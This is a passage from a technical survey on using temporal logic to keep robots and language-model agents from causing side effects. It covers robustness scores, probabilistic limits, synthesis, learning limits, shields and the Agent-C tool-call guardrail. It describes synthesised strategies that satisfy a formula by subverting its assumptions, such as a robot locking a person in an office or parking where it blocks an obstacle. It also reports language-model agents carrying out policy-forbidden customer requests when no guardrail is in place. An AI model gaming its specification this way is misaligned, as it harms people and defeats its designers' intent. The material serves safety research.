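$$\rho(x\ge c,\,t)=x_t-c,\qquad \rho(\varphi\land\psi,\,t)=\min\big(\rho(\varphi,t),\,\rho(\psi,t)\big),\qquad \rho(G\varphi,\,t)=\min_{t'\ge t}\rho(\varphi,t').$$

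"Or" and "eventually" use the maximum instead. Subramani and colleagues do not treat STL separately, because it is equivalent to LTL when states and time are discrete. The equivalence holds for STL's verdicts, but its robustness score gives each run a real number, so it can rank more than two runs.

Suppose the designer requires that the robot always stay at least 0.5 m from the vase and that the door opening always be at least 0.8 m wide. Some plausible measurements give:

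| Route | Closest distance to vase | Narrowest door opening | Vase margin | Door margin | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 2.0 m | 0.9 m | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Middle | 0.7 m | 0 m | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Short | 0 m | 0.9 m | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 |

All three routes get different scores, but the short route ranks above the middle one because the door can miss its limit by more metres than the robot can miss its limit for the vase. The designer can correct this by multiplying the vase margin by 10, which lowers the short route's score to −5. So she has to supply weights as well as the limits of 0.5 m and 0.8 m.

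Robustness measures how far a run is from the limit, not how much harm it does. A robot that comes within 10 cm of the vase scores −0.4, and one that smashes it scores −0.5. Since the minimum keeps only the worst margin, smashing a second vase does not change the score. Robustness is better for rewarding caution, because a run with a robustness of 0.1 still satisfies the rule as long as every measurement is off by less than 10 cm.

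### Limits on the probability of harm

Probabilistic CTL (PCTL) replaces "on all paths" and "on some path" with a bound on probability. The formula $P_{\le p}[\psi]$ is true in a state if the paths from there that satisfy $\psi$ have a total probability of at most $p$. The designer can set a stricter bound for a more serious harm:

$$P_{\le 0.01}[F\,\neg\mathit{vase}]\;\land\;P_{\le 0.2}[F\,\neg\mathit{door}].$$

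If the robot slows down on the short route and breaks the vase in only 0.5% of deliveries, it satisfies both halves of the formula. Taking the middle route always shuts the door, so a robot that uses it for every delivery violates the second half. A robot that takes the middle route in one delivery out of five and the long route in the rest stays within the limit.

The designer also has to decide what period the limit covers. If the robot makes 200 deliveries past the same vase, the vase survives them all with probability $0.995^{200}\approx0.37$. To keep the total risk below 1%, the risk per delivery would have to be about one in 20,000.

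A PCTL formula is also either satisfied or not, this time by a whole policy, so a single formula cannot rank the three routes either. A robot that satisfies the vase limit at 0.9% has no reason to be more careful, even if more care had no drawbacks. Subramani and colleagues prove that no scoring of individual runs can reproduce such a threshold if the agent maximises the expected score. Such an agent gains by making high-scoring runs more likely, even after it has met the threshold. A designer who wants both a limit and a further reduction in the remaining risk therefore has to combine the threshold with a penalty.

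### Severity that depends on the whole run

The methods so far need someone to write down which harms are worse. In *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2023), an agent learns this from examples, for harms that depend on history. For example, a passenger may tolerate a self-driving car that occasionally speeds through a puddle but not one that does so all the time, and the car's model may not record how often it has happened.

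In this method, an observer, typically a person, labels complete runs as having no side effect, a mild one or a severe one. The agent learns a finite-state controller, a small probabilistic automaton that reads a run and predicts its label. It then plans using the environment and the controller together. The user sets a slack, which is how much worse the agent may do at its task, and a tolerance for each category of side effect.

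The method was tested in two simulated domains, each on a 15 × 15 grid. In the first, a robot pushes a box across a floor with a rug. Dirtying up to 25% of the rug is a mild side effect, and dirtying more is severe. In the second, a car drives to a destination. Driving fast through puddles for more than 25% of the route is mild if no pedestrians are near, and doing it near pedestrians is severe.

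| | Box pushing | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 75 | 300 |
| Accuracy with 4 controller states | 67.0% | 67.0% |
| Controller states chosen for planning | 8 | 7 |
| Accuracy with that number | 91.4% | 89.3% |
| Severe side effects, ignoring them in planning | 95% of runs | 100% of runs |
| Severe side effects, new method with 20% slack | 0 | 0 |

With 20% slack, the new method also avoided all mild side effects. With 15% slack it still succeeded in the driving domain, but in box pushing it found no policy that met the limits. An earlier method, which assumes that each harm belongs to a single action, still caused severe side effects in at least 94% of runs when it used a learned model.

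A small box-pushing example shows another reason for the difference. The robot can protect the rug by wrapping the box, which costs 5, and the slack is also 5. The earlier method divides the slack among the states, and with a discount of 0.99 each state gets only $0.01\times5=0.05$. The robot can therefore never wrap the box, even though the total slack would cover the cost. The new method can use all the slack in a single state.

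The results are good evidence that a small controller can be enough to avoid this kind of harm. They are weaker evidence about people's judgements, since the severity rules in both domains were simple percentages chosen for the experiment. LTL also cannot express a rule such as "more than 25% of the route" exactly for routes of every length, because no finite-state automaton can check it. The learned controllers only approximate it. The designer still has to supply the propositions the controller reads.

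### Strict priority or a price

Strict priorities can make a robot useless. If "never shut the door" ranks above delivery and the long route is closed, the robot leaves the parcel where it is. The problem is worse when outcomes are uncertain, because almost any movement carries a tiny risk to the vase, so a robot that puts the vase strictly first should stand still. Lower priorities also have little effect, because the planner considers them only when policies tie on the higher ones, and two policies rarely carry exactly the same risk.

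With weights, the robot accepts any harm if the gain is large enough. Suppose breaking the vase adds 10 penalty points and each step adds 1. The short route, which breaks the vase, totals 12 points, so the robot takes it whenever the best harmless route takes 13 steps or more. A higher weight on the vase raises this threshold but doesn't remove it. Such a trade-off may be reasonable for a vase, but a designer may want no number of saved steps to justify injuring someone.

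The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem from decision theory makes the disagreement more precise. When only finitely many runs are possible, a ranking of lotteries over them can be represented by expected scores exactly when it satisfies certain axioms. One of these, continuity, rules out strict priorities. Suppose a designer prefers a delivery with the vase intact to no delivery, and prefers no delivery to a broken vase. Continuity requires her to accept some small enough risk to the vase for the sake of the delivery, whereas under a strict priority she would accept none. Subramani and colleagues leave open whether objectives that violate the axioms are reasonable. Continuity seems right for household objects, since people accept small risks to them every day, such as when they carry parcels past vases.

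For the many harms that lie between these cases, designers can combine the two approaches. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) sorts rules into a strict hierarchy and gives each rule a weight within its level. Because a strict top level could stop a robot from moving at all, designers can replace it with a probability limit and use weights to choose among the policies that stay within the limit. In the delivery example, the designer could cap the yearly risk to the vase at 1% and set a penalty of 3 steps for a shut door. The robot would then take the long route when it is open and the middle route when it is not, as long as its total risk to the vase stays below the cap.

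## Computing behaviour that satisfies a formula

A risk limit or a penalty for a shut door has no effect until some procedure turns the specification into a policy. If the robot has a complete model and can predict everything that happens, it can plan a path. If other people act in ways it can't predict, it needs a strategy that works whatever they do. If it doesn't know how likely the outcomes of its actions are, it has to learn by trial and error.

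### Planning with a known model

To satisfy a formula, a planner runs the formula's automaton alongside the environment and searches the combined states for a path to an accepting one. For $F\,\mathit{delivered}$, the automaton only records whether the parcel has arrived. A planner that minimises path length checks every state it can reach in one step, then in two, and so on. After one step it has reached one state on each of the three routes, and the vase is broken in the state on the short route. After two steps the short route reaches *delivered*, so the planner stops and returns that route.

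For the formula $G\,\mathit{vase}\land F\,\mathit{delivered}$, the first step of the short route moves the automaton to Broken, so the planner discards that branch and keeps searching until it reaches delivery at step 3 of the middle route.

Adding a requirement can only remove paths, so it never makes the shortest path shorter. If the only requirement is $F\,\mathit{delivered}$, a planner that minimises length takes a harmful route whenever one is shorter than every harmless route. A better search algorithm doesn't help, because that route is the best answer to the problem as the designer stated it.

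Some tasks never end, such as visiting the kitchen and the office again and again. For such a task, the planner searches for a path to an accepting state and then for a loop that returns to the same state. Following the path and then repeating the loop forever satisfies the formula.

A forbidden condition can become unavoidable before it holds. Suppose the robot enters a passage too narrow to turn round in, with the vase at the far end. The vase is still intact, but the robot can no longer reach the office without breaking it. The planner of Steinmetz and colleagues learns from its own search and also uses abstractions, which are simplified versions of the problem, to detect such states. These abstractions merge states but keep every original path, so if the robot can't avoid the condition in the abstraction, it can't avoid it in the real problem. In their experiment, their techniques also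 often did better than methods that rewrite the condition into the planning problem.

### Synthesis as a game

A person in the office may do things the planner cannot predict. Synthesis treats this as a game between the system (the robot) and the environment (the person). The players take turns, and a strategy for the robot is a rule for choosing its next move based on everything that has happened so far. The strategy is winning if every run it allows satisfies the formula, whatever the person does.

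For $F\,\mathit{delivered}$, an algorithm can find a winning strategy by working backwards:

1. Collect the states where *delivered* is true.
2. Add each state where it is the robot's turn and at least one move leads into the collection.
3. Add each state where it is the person's turn and all her moves lead into the collection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there is nothing to add. The robot can force a delivery from exactly the states in the collection.

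The backward search for $EF\,p$ relies on the person's cooperation, but this one does not. For $G\,\mathit{vase}$, the algorithm starts with all states in which the vase is intact and removes those from which the robot can't guarantee staying in the set. If the person can always reach the vase and knock it over, no states remain, and the robot has no winning strategy.

Pnueli and Rosner proved in 1989 that LTL synthesis takes doubly exponential time in the length of the formula in the worst case. A standard method translates the formula into an automaton, which can be exponentially larger than the formula, and then makes the automaton deterministic, which can cause a second exponential increase. The function $2^{2^n}$ is already about 4.3 billion for $n=5$. Many useful formulas stay far below this limit. For example, the automaton for $G\,\mathit{vase}\land F\,\mathit{delivered}$ has three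 states.

A designer can avoid the worst case by using a smaller language. GR(1), short for "generalised reactivity of rank 1", contains formulas of the form

$$(GF\,a_1\land\dots\land GF\,a_m)\;\to\;(GF\,g_1\land\dots\land GF\,g_n).$$

This means that if the environment makes each $a_i$ true again and again, the robot makes each $g_j$ true again and again. Designers can also include safety conditions, for example by restricting the moves in the game. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, state that GR(1) games can be solved in time quadratic in the size of the state space. The state space can still be large, since 20 propositions allow about a million labels.

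### Locking the person in

Suppose the robot now brings parcels regularly but can enter the office only while the person is out, because her chair blocks the door. She might stay at her desk forever, so no strategy can guarantee deliveries. The designer therefore adds the assumption that she goes out again and again:

$$GF\,\mathit{out}\to GF\,\mathit{delivery}$$

The robot can also lock the office door from the corridor. If the person goes out repeatedly whenever she can, three possible strategies give these results:

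| What the robot does | $GF\,\mathit{out}$ | $GF\,\mathit{delivery}$ | Whole formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits until she goes out, then delivers | true | true | true |
| Waits in the corridor and never delivers | true | false | false |
| Locks the door while she is inside | false | false | true |

An implication is true whenever its first half is false. The robot makes the assumption false by locking the door permanently, so it satisfies the formula without delivering anything. It also traps someone inside, even though the synthesis algorithm is correct.

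In the broken vase example, the formula omits the vase, so the robot is indifferent to it. This formula does mention the person's freedom to leave, and it gives the robot a reason to take that freedom away. The designer could replace "implies" with "and", so that the robot must guarantee both halves. But the robot can't guarantee that she will go out unless it can force her out, which would be another side effect.

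Majumdar and colleagues report that synthesis tools regularly produce strategies that satisfy a specification by preventing the designer's assumptions from being met. In their example, a robot and a moving obstacle share a maze of six cells, in two rows of three. Walls separate the upper and lower cells on the left and right, so both must use the middle cells to change rows. The robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners, on the assumption that the obstacle keeps visiting the other two. The intended strategy is to wait until the obstacle has moved out of the way and then pass. In the strategy that a tool called slugs produced, the robot waits until the obstacle has gone up, then moves into the lower left corner and stays there forever, so the obstacle can never return to it. If the obstacle doesn't set off at the start, the robot parks in the middle passage. The robot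 never visits the upper left corner, but the strategy still satisfies the specification because the assumption about the obstacle no longer holds.

### Keeping the assumptions achievable

The remedy that Majumdar and colleagues propose is to require a non-conflicting strategy as well. However a run has gone so far, the environment must still have some way to continue that satisfies its assumptions. For the office, this is the reversibility formula on the closed loop,

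$$A_\pi G\,E_\pi F\,\mathit{out},$$

where $\pi$ is the robot's strategy and the branches come from the person's choices. After the robot locks the door for good, no continuation contains *out*, so the strategy fails. The waiting strategy passes. If the person simply never goes out although the door is open, the robot may fail to deliver and still be correct.

The requirement refers to alternative continuations, so no change to the LTL formula can replace it, but it adds little to the computing time. The usual GR(1) algorithm nests three loops, each of which repeats a calculation on sets of states until nothing changes, and the new algorithm nests four. For $n$ states, the general bound for $d$ such alternating loops is $n^{\lceil d/2\rceil}$, which is $n^2$ for both three and four loops. On the maze, the new algorithm finds the intended strategy.

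Researchers have proposed other remedies, which Majumdar and colleagues compare with their own:

- Obliging games also keep the environment's options open, but the system must win even if the environment breaks its assumptions. This makes them harder to win.
- Cooperative reactive synthesis first looks for a strategy that guarantees both the assumptions and the task. If there is none, it settles for a strategy that works when the environment cooperates in the right way.
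- Assume-admissible synthesis relies on the environment playing sensibly for its own goals, which is a stronger assumption than that it will do its part if nothing prevents it.

A non-conflicting strategy protects only what the designer wrote as an assumption, so it doesn't stop the robot from locking in a colleague whose movements don't matter for the deliveries. As with other uses of $EF$, the requirement also has no time limit, so the robot may lock a person in for a week if it will eventually open the door.

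### Checking for vacuous satisfaction

A designer can also look for the problem after synthesis. A system satisfies a formula vacuously if part of the formula makes no difference to the result. To test this, software replaces that part with something harder to satisfy and checks the formula again. In the office, the strictest replacement for $GF\,\mathit{delivery}$ is *false*, which gives

$$GF\,\mathit{out}\to\mathit{false}.$$

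The robot that locks the door immediately still satisfies the new formula, so its success didn't depend on deliveries. The robot that waits doesn't satisfy it, because in some runs the person keeps going out.

A vacuity warning does not always indicate a fault. The long route satisfies $G(\neg\mathit{door}\to F\,\mathit{door})$ vacuously because the door never shuts, which is what the designer wants. The check can also miss a real fault. Suppose the robot locks the door if the person is at her desk at noon on the first day and otherwise makes its deliveries normally. On some runs she goes out repeatedly and gets her parcels, so the formula with *false* fails and the check raises no warning. Requiring a non-conflicting strategy rules out this robot, because the requirement applies to every state that the strategy can reach, including those after noon.

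### Learning on the product of environment and automaton

If the transition probabilities are unknown, the robot can use reinforcement learning. The standard model is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which each action in each state leads to the possible next states with fixed probabilities. As in planning, the learner works on the product, whose states combine a state of the environment with a state of the formula's automaton. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) explain in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* that the learner doesn't have to build the product in advance. It acts, observes the next environment state, and updates the automaton's state using the new label. The learned policy can depend on the automaton's state, so the robot can act differently before and after delivery.

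The learning task then becomes a reachability problem. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) describes two steps: finding the states from which some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, and then maximising the probability of reaching them. For $G\,\mathit{vase}\land F\,\mathit{delivered}$, these states include those after delivery in which the robot can keep the vase intact with probability 1.

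The region depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. A learner that treats a one-in-a-million breakage as impossible may therefore compute the wrong region and the wrong policy.

### Why "the vase never breaks" is not learnable

Learning theorists usually ask for a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. The designer chooses an error $\epsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$. After a number of samples that depends only on $\epsilon$, $\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions, the learned policy must be within $\epsilon$ of the best one with probability at least $1-\delta$. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that such a guarantee is possible for an LTL formula if and only if, for some fixed $H$, the first $H$ steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies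 the formula. This condition holds for "the vase is intact for the first 100 steps" but not for $G\,\mathit{vase}$.

Their proof uses pairs of environments that a learner can't tell apart. In the vase example, a robot works beside the vase and uses its left or right arm at each step. In room 1, the left arm has probability $p$ of nudging the vase into a cupboard, where nothing can break it, and the right arm has probability $p$ of breaking it. Otherwise nothing changes. In room 2, the arms' effects are swapped. In each room, the best policy always uses the safe arm and keeps the vase intact with probability 1, while always using the other arm eventually breaks it with probability 1.

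1. Under any policy, the vase eventually ends up in the cupboard or broken. A policy's success probabilities in the two rooms add up to 1, because each choice that is safe in one room is dangerous in the other. So for $\epsilon$ below 1/2, no policy is within $\epsilon$ of the best in both rooms.
2. If nothing has happened to the vase in $N$ trials, the data are equally likely in both rooms. In at least one of them, the learner then picks a good policy with probability at most 1/2.
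3. The probability that nothing happens in $N$ trials is at least $(1-p)^N$. The learner therefore fails in that room with probability at least $\tfrac12(1-p)^N$. To keep this below $\delta$, it needs

$$N\ge\frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

With $\delta=0.05$, this is 22 trials for $p=0.1$, about 2,300 for $p=0.001$ and about 2.3 million for $p=0.000001$. Since $p$ can be arbitrarily small, no number of samples fixed in advance is enough.

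Yang and colleagues extend the proof to other formulas by showing that any formula that no fixed number of steps can settle has a run whose verdict could still change after any number of steps. For example, a run in which a vase stays intact forever satisfies $G\,\mathit{vase}$, but breaking the vase at any later step would violate the formula. They label the states of the two environments with such runs and repeat the argument. The result holds even if the learner has a simulator that can start from any state. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) independently proved that no learning algorithm has PAC guarantees for safety or reachability in general.

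Yang and colleagues also tested existing learning algorithms. In one set of experiments, with $p$ between 0.1 and 0.001, the number of samples needed to find a near-optimal policy with probability 0.9 rose steeply as $p$ fell.

The theorem doesn't affect a single delivery with a deadline, because its outcome is known after a fixed number of steps. But long finite tasks can still need an impractical amount of data. To be 95% sure, from trials alone, that one way of working has a 0.95 probability of keeping the vase intact for a million steps, the robot needs about 58 million trials without a breakage.

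### Knowing the smallest probability

If the designer knows a lower bound $p_{\min}$ on every nonzero transition probability, she can run enough trials to make it unlikely that she misses a possible breakage. With $p_{\min}=0.01$, the probability that an arm that could break the vase doesn't do so in 299 trials is less than 5%. A designer may know such a bound for a board game with dice, but it is hard to see where she would get one for a robot arm near a vase.

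The algorithm of Perez and colleagues uses a related quantity, the $\epsilon$-recurrence time $T$. Every run in a finite environment with a fixed policy eventually enters a set of states that it can't leave, and then keeps revisiting all of them. $T$ is the number of steps within which the run visits every state in such a set twice, with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. After that, its behaviour so far shows what it will do forever. In the two rooms, a smaller $p$ makes $T$ larger, because the robot can spend a long time beside the vase before anything happens.

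If the designer knows only $p_{\min}$ and the number of states $|S|$, she can use the bound

$$T\le 2|S|\,\frac{\log(\epsilon/2)}{\log\!\big(1-p_{\min}^{|S|}\big)}.$$

This bound can be far too high. In one of their tests, a robot must keep visiting two cells of a grid and avoid a trap. The product has 12 states, $\epsilon$ is 0.05 and the true recurrence time is 19 steps. With a smallest transition probability of 0.2, which is the chance that a move leaves the robot where it is, the bound exceeds 20 billion.

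Given $T$, the algorithm counts how often it has tried each action in each state. Until it has tried an action often enough, it assumes the action is certain to lead to success, which encourages exploration. The final policy is within $6\epsilon$ of the best with probability at least $1-\delta$. In the grid, $6\epsilon$ is 0.3, and the theory requires about 71 million tries of each action in each state. The program took about 40 minutes, and every policy it returned was optimal. Perez and colleagues suggest that far fewer tries may be enough in practice, and a second experiment supported this.

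The optimism is a drawback for avoiding side effects, because a robot that expects every untested action to succeed will try the ones that break vases. This kind of learning should therefore run in a simulator unless a shield blocks the dangerous actions.

Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, measure performance during learning instead. Their main algorithm handles formulas of the form $\neg\mathit{Avoid}\;U\;\mathit{Goal}$, such as "the vase stays intact until delivery". The regret in each episode is the gap between the best possible probability of success and the current policy's. They prove that the average regret tends to 0 as the number of episodes grows. Other LTL formulas reduce to this form once the learner knows which transitions are possible, and learning that again requires $p_{\min}$. A low average still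 allows occasional bad policies, and Palasamudram and colleagues point out that there may be infinitely many of them.

### Discounting the distant future

The designer can also change the logic. In *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023) give each temporal operator a discount factor $\lambda$ below 1, so that a run gets a score between 0 and 1:

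- $F_\lambda\,p$ scores $\lambda^n$, where $n$ is the first time at which $p$ is true, or 0 if $p$ never becomes true.
- $G_\lambda\,p$ scores $1-\lambda^m$, where $m$ is the first time at which $p$ is false, or 1 if $p$ is always true.
- "And" takes the lower of the two scores.

They prove that discounted LTL has a PAC learning algorithm that needs no knowledge of the transition probabilities. A rare breakage will probably happen late, when it hardly affects the score. With $\lambda=0.9$, the three delivery routes score as follows:

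| Formula | Short | Middle | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| $F_\lambda\,\mathit{delivered}$ | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| $G_\lambda\,\mathit{vase}$ | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| $F_\lambda\,\mathit{delivered}\land G_\lambda\,\mathit{vase}$ | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

The first row again favours the route that breaks the vase, because discounting, like minimising path length, rewards speed. The last row gives a sensible order.

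But discounting makes the learning problem easier by giving late harm little weight. With $\lambda=0.99$, a robot that is certain to break the vase at step 500 still scores 0.993 on $G_\lambda\,\mathit{vase}$. Alur and colleagues show that when the two halves of the combined formula conflict, the best policy delays the violation until their scores are about equal, at $\lambda^n=0.5$. If only the short route is open and $\lambda=0.99$, the robot waits for about 69 steps and then breaks the vase on its way to the office. Ordinary LTL gives every policy a score of 0 here, so it provides no reason to break the vase or to spare it.

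Discounting also affects how much memory the best policy needs. If different operators have different discount factors, the best policy may need unlimited memory. With a single factor, a reward machine can reproduce the scores, and finite memory is enough. *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that, for tasks described by finite automata, an algorithm with PAC guarantees for ordinary discounted rewards keeps those guarantees when the task's automaton becomes part of the environment.

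### Results from 2025 and 2026

The impossibility result still stands, but recent work has clarified what a learner can achieve despite it. Palasamudram and colleagues give an algorithm that works without knowing $p_{\min}$. At stage $k$ it assumes that every possible transition has probability at least $1/2^k$, and it also sets $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ to $1/2^k$. Eventually the assumption is true and $\epsilon$ is smaller than the gap between the best policies and the next best. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and from some stage on every policy it produces is optimal.

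The algorithm can't detect when it has reached that stage. If the smallest probability is one in a million, its guess is too high until stage 20, and the data at stage 10 may contain no sign of this. A designer deciding now whether to put the robot in an office therefore has no guarantee about its current policy.

Other work improves the guarantees for particular cases. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) gives near-optimal bounds on the number of samples for some tasks that involve returning to certain states repeatedly, if the learner can sample any action in any state. It leaves a broader class of objectives, which includes all of LTL, for future work. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) lists two further open problems for its method: dropping all assumptions about the environment, and handling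 continuous states and actions, such as those of a real robot arm.

Testing a finished policy has the same limit as learning one. In *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) ask whether one can prove from samples that a fixed policy reaches its target with probability 1. The proof is a certificate, a function that assigns each state a nonnegative number. Outside the target, this number must fall on average by at least some fixed amount at each step. One example is the expected number of steps until delivery. A tester who knows the transition probabilities can check this condition directly.

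Without a known $p_{\min}$, no algorithm can reliably learn such a certificate, or even check one, with a number of samples that depends only on the size of the environment and the failure probability. Suppose the only step that leads to the office succeeds with a tiny probability. Until the tester has seen it succeed, the data also fit an environment in which the robot never arrives. The same reasoning applies to $G\,\mathit{vase}$, since any number of tests without a breakage is compatible with a small enough risk of one. Akshay and colleagues prove that an algorithm can learn a correct certificate when $p_{\min}$ is known. In their experiments, certificates often remained valid even when the approximation was less accurate than the proof requires.

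## Blocking rule-breaking actions at run time

No fixed number of tests can prove that a policy will never break the vase, but the designer can have software check each action while the policy runs and block any that would break a rule. The software doesn't need to know how the policy chooses its actions, so this approach also suits agents built on language models.

### Monitors and shields

A monitor is a program that tracks the state of a safety property's automaton during a run, reading the new label after each step. On the short route, the label for time 1 lacks *vase*, so a monitor for $G\,\mathit{vase}$ moves to the state Broken and raises an alarm. The alarm is correct, but the robot has already broken the vase. An alarm would be more useful if the robot had shut a door, which somebody could then reopen.

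*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2018) introduced shields for learning agents, which block actions before they cause damage. A shield combines the automaton with a model of how actions change the environment. When the robot proposes the first step of the short route, the model predicts a broken vase, which would move the automaton to Broken, so the shield blocks the step. The first steps of the middle and long routes keep the vase intact, so the robot can choose between them, or the shield can choose for it.

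Looking one step ahead is enough in this case. Suppose instead that the short route begins with a ramp too steep to stop on, and the robot hits the vase at step 2. After step 1 the vase is still intact, so a one-step check allows the robot onto the ramp. A shield uses the backward search for synthesis games to find in advance the states from which the robot can still keep the rule. It blocks any action that could lead out of these states, including the step onto the ramp.

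| | Before the robot steps onto the ramp | On the ramp | After the collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | allows the step | allows the step | raises an alarm |
| One-step check | allows the step | finds no safe action | – |
| Shield | blocks the step | – | – |

For a rule like $G\,\mathit{vase}$, the shield needs a model of which outcomes are possible, but not of how likely they are. With a good enough model, a robot could therefore learn by trial and error in a real office without breaking the vase. If the model omits one of the ways the vase can break, the shield does not protect against it.

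A shield for a safety property doesn't ensure that the robot finishes its task. If the robot keeps proposing the short route and the shield keeps making it wait, $G\,\mathit{vase}$ stays true but the parcel never arrives. A shield can also be too strict. If every movement near the vase carries a tiny risk, a shield that blocks any movement that could break it leaves the robot standing still.

A badly chosen rule can even make the shield cause harm. If the designer protects $G\,\mathit{apple}$ and the robot can save the apple only by snatching it from the person, the shield blocks every other action.

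### Rules for tool calls

A language-model agent acts on the world through tool calls. Each call is a structured request that names a function and its arguments, such as "get the details of order 123". Ordinary software carries out these requests, so it can check each one first. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a system called Agent-C that does this.

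The developer writes rules about calls in a small language with five main forms. If $p$ and $q$ are calls to two different tools and $c$ is a condition on a call's arguments, the rules correspond to these LTL formulas:

| Rule | Meaning | LTL |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Every $p$ comes after some $q$ | $G\neg p\lor(\neg p\;U\;q)$ |
| After | Every $p$ comes before some $q$ | $G(p\to F q)$ |
| Seq | The agent calls $p$ and later $q$ | $F(p\land F q)$ |
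| Forall | Every $p$ meets condition $c$ | $G(p\to c)$ |
| Exists | Some $p$ meets condition $c$ | $F(p\land c)$ |

Agent-C's rules can also contain variables for data, which plain LTL lacks. One rule for an online shop requires the agent to identify a customer before it looks up her order. In slightly simplified form, it reads

$$\forall t\,\Big(\mathit{call}_t=\mathit{details}(o)\to\exists t'<t:\;\mathit{call}_{t'}=\mathit{find\_user}\,\land\,\mathit{output}_{t'}=\mathit{owner}_t(o)\Big).$$

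In words, whenever the agent asks for the details of order $o$, an earlier search for the customer must have returned the person who owns $o$. This rule covers every order, whereas in LTL the developer would need a separate formula for each combination of order and customer.

The rule gets the owner from the shop's database. The record of earlier calls may not contain such facts, so Agent-C reads them through lookup functions that the tools' developers provide.

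### Checking a call before it runs

When the agent's next step is a tool call, Agent-C works as follows:

1. The language model writes the name of a tool and the arguments for the call.
2. Agent-C looks up the facts that the rules mention, such as the owner of the order.
3. It adds the proposed call to the list of earlier calls and translates the list and the rules into first-order logic. It then passes the result to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together.
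4. If they can, some continuation of the run satisfies every rule, and the software carries out the call.
5. If they can't, Agent-C discards the call and the model writes another. After a set number of failures, Agent-C gives the model an error message, and the model can try something else at its next step.

The test in step 4 fails exactly when the calls so far, including the new one, form a bad prefix. Agent-C can therefore reject a call before it breaks any rule. Suppose one rule requires the agent to close every file it opens and another forbids it to close files. Once a file is open, no continuation satisfies both rules, so Agent-C rejects the call that would open one.

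Agent-C has no model of what the tools do, however. If the tool for closing files is broken, the formulas still have a solution, so Agent-C lets the agent open the file. A shield with an accurate model would block the call to open the file if the rule required the file to actually be closed.

Because Agent-C has no model to predict the side effects of a call, a rule can refer to the database just before the call and to the outputs of earlier calls, but not to what the call will change. If a delivery robot used Agent-C, the developer could forbid the call "take the short route", but only if she already knew that this route breaks the vase. If she instead wrote a rule that the vase must stay intact, Agent-C could react to the damage only at the next call, as a monitor would.

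### Agent-C's guarantee

Kamath and colleagues prove that if the calls so far comply with the rules and Agent-C allows another call, the longer list also complies. It follows that every run that ends normally satisfies the rules. The result doesn't depend on how good the language model is or what the user asks for, but it has several conditions:

- The lookup functions must report the database correctly, and no other process may change the data while the agent is working.
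- The rules may use only information that exists at the time of the check. Otherwise the output of an approved call could turn a compliant run into a violation.
- The run must end normally. If the agent tries to stop before it has made a call that an After rule requires, Agent-C ends the run with an error. It can't force the agent to make the call.

The solver has a time limit of two minutes. Agent-C discards any call that the solver has not confirmed, so a slow check can block a legitimate action but can't allow a violation. The guarantee covers only the rules as the developer wrote them, and translating a policy from ordinary language into formulas can introduce mistakes.

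### Tests in a shop and an airline

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a second language model plays the customer. It has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline, each with a written policy that the agent must follow. "Safe success" here means that the agent completed the task and obeyed the policy:

| Model and setting | Obeyed the policy, no guardrail | Safe success, no guardrail | Safe success, Agent-C |
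|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

With Agent-C, every model obeyed the policy in every task. This mainly confirms that the program works as proved. The gain in safe success is more informative because the theorem doesn't guarantee it. All these models date from 2025, so the figures without a guardrail may not apply to newer ones.

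The researchers also wrote 34 tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. Without a guardrail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the forbidden request in 5 of the 17 shop tasks and 2 of the 17 airline tasks. With Agent-C, no model carried out any of the forbidden requests.

Agent-C's checks raised the average time for an ordinary task with Qwen3-32B from 333 seconds without a guardrail to 480 seconds. When Agent-C rejects a call from an open model, it can return to the point where the model began writing that call. Companies that sell access to closed models don't provide the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C has to send the whole prompt again. When tested with the small open model Qwen3-8B, resending the whole prompt reduced safe success in the shop from 42.1% to 36.5%.

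### Evaluating finished runs with LTL

Temporal formulas can also be used to judge what an agent has done, without blocking anything. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use them this way in RAS-Eval, a benchmark presented in *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks*. It has 200 normal tasks and 800 in which an attacker has tampered with something the agent uses. The current version tests eight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, in eight harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools.

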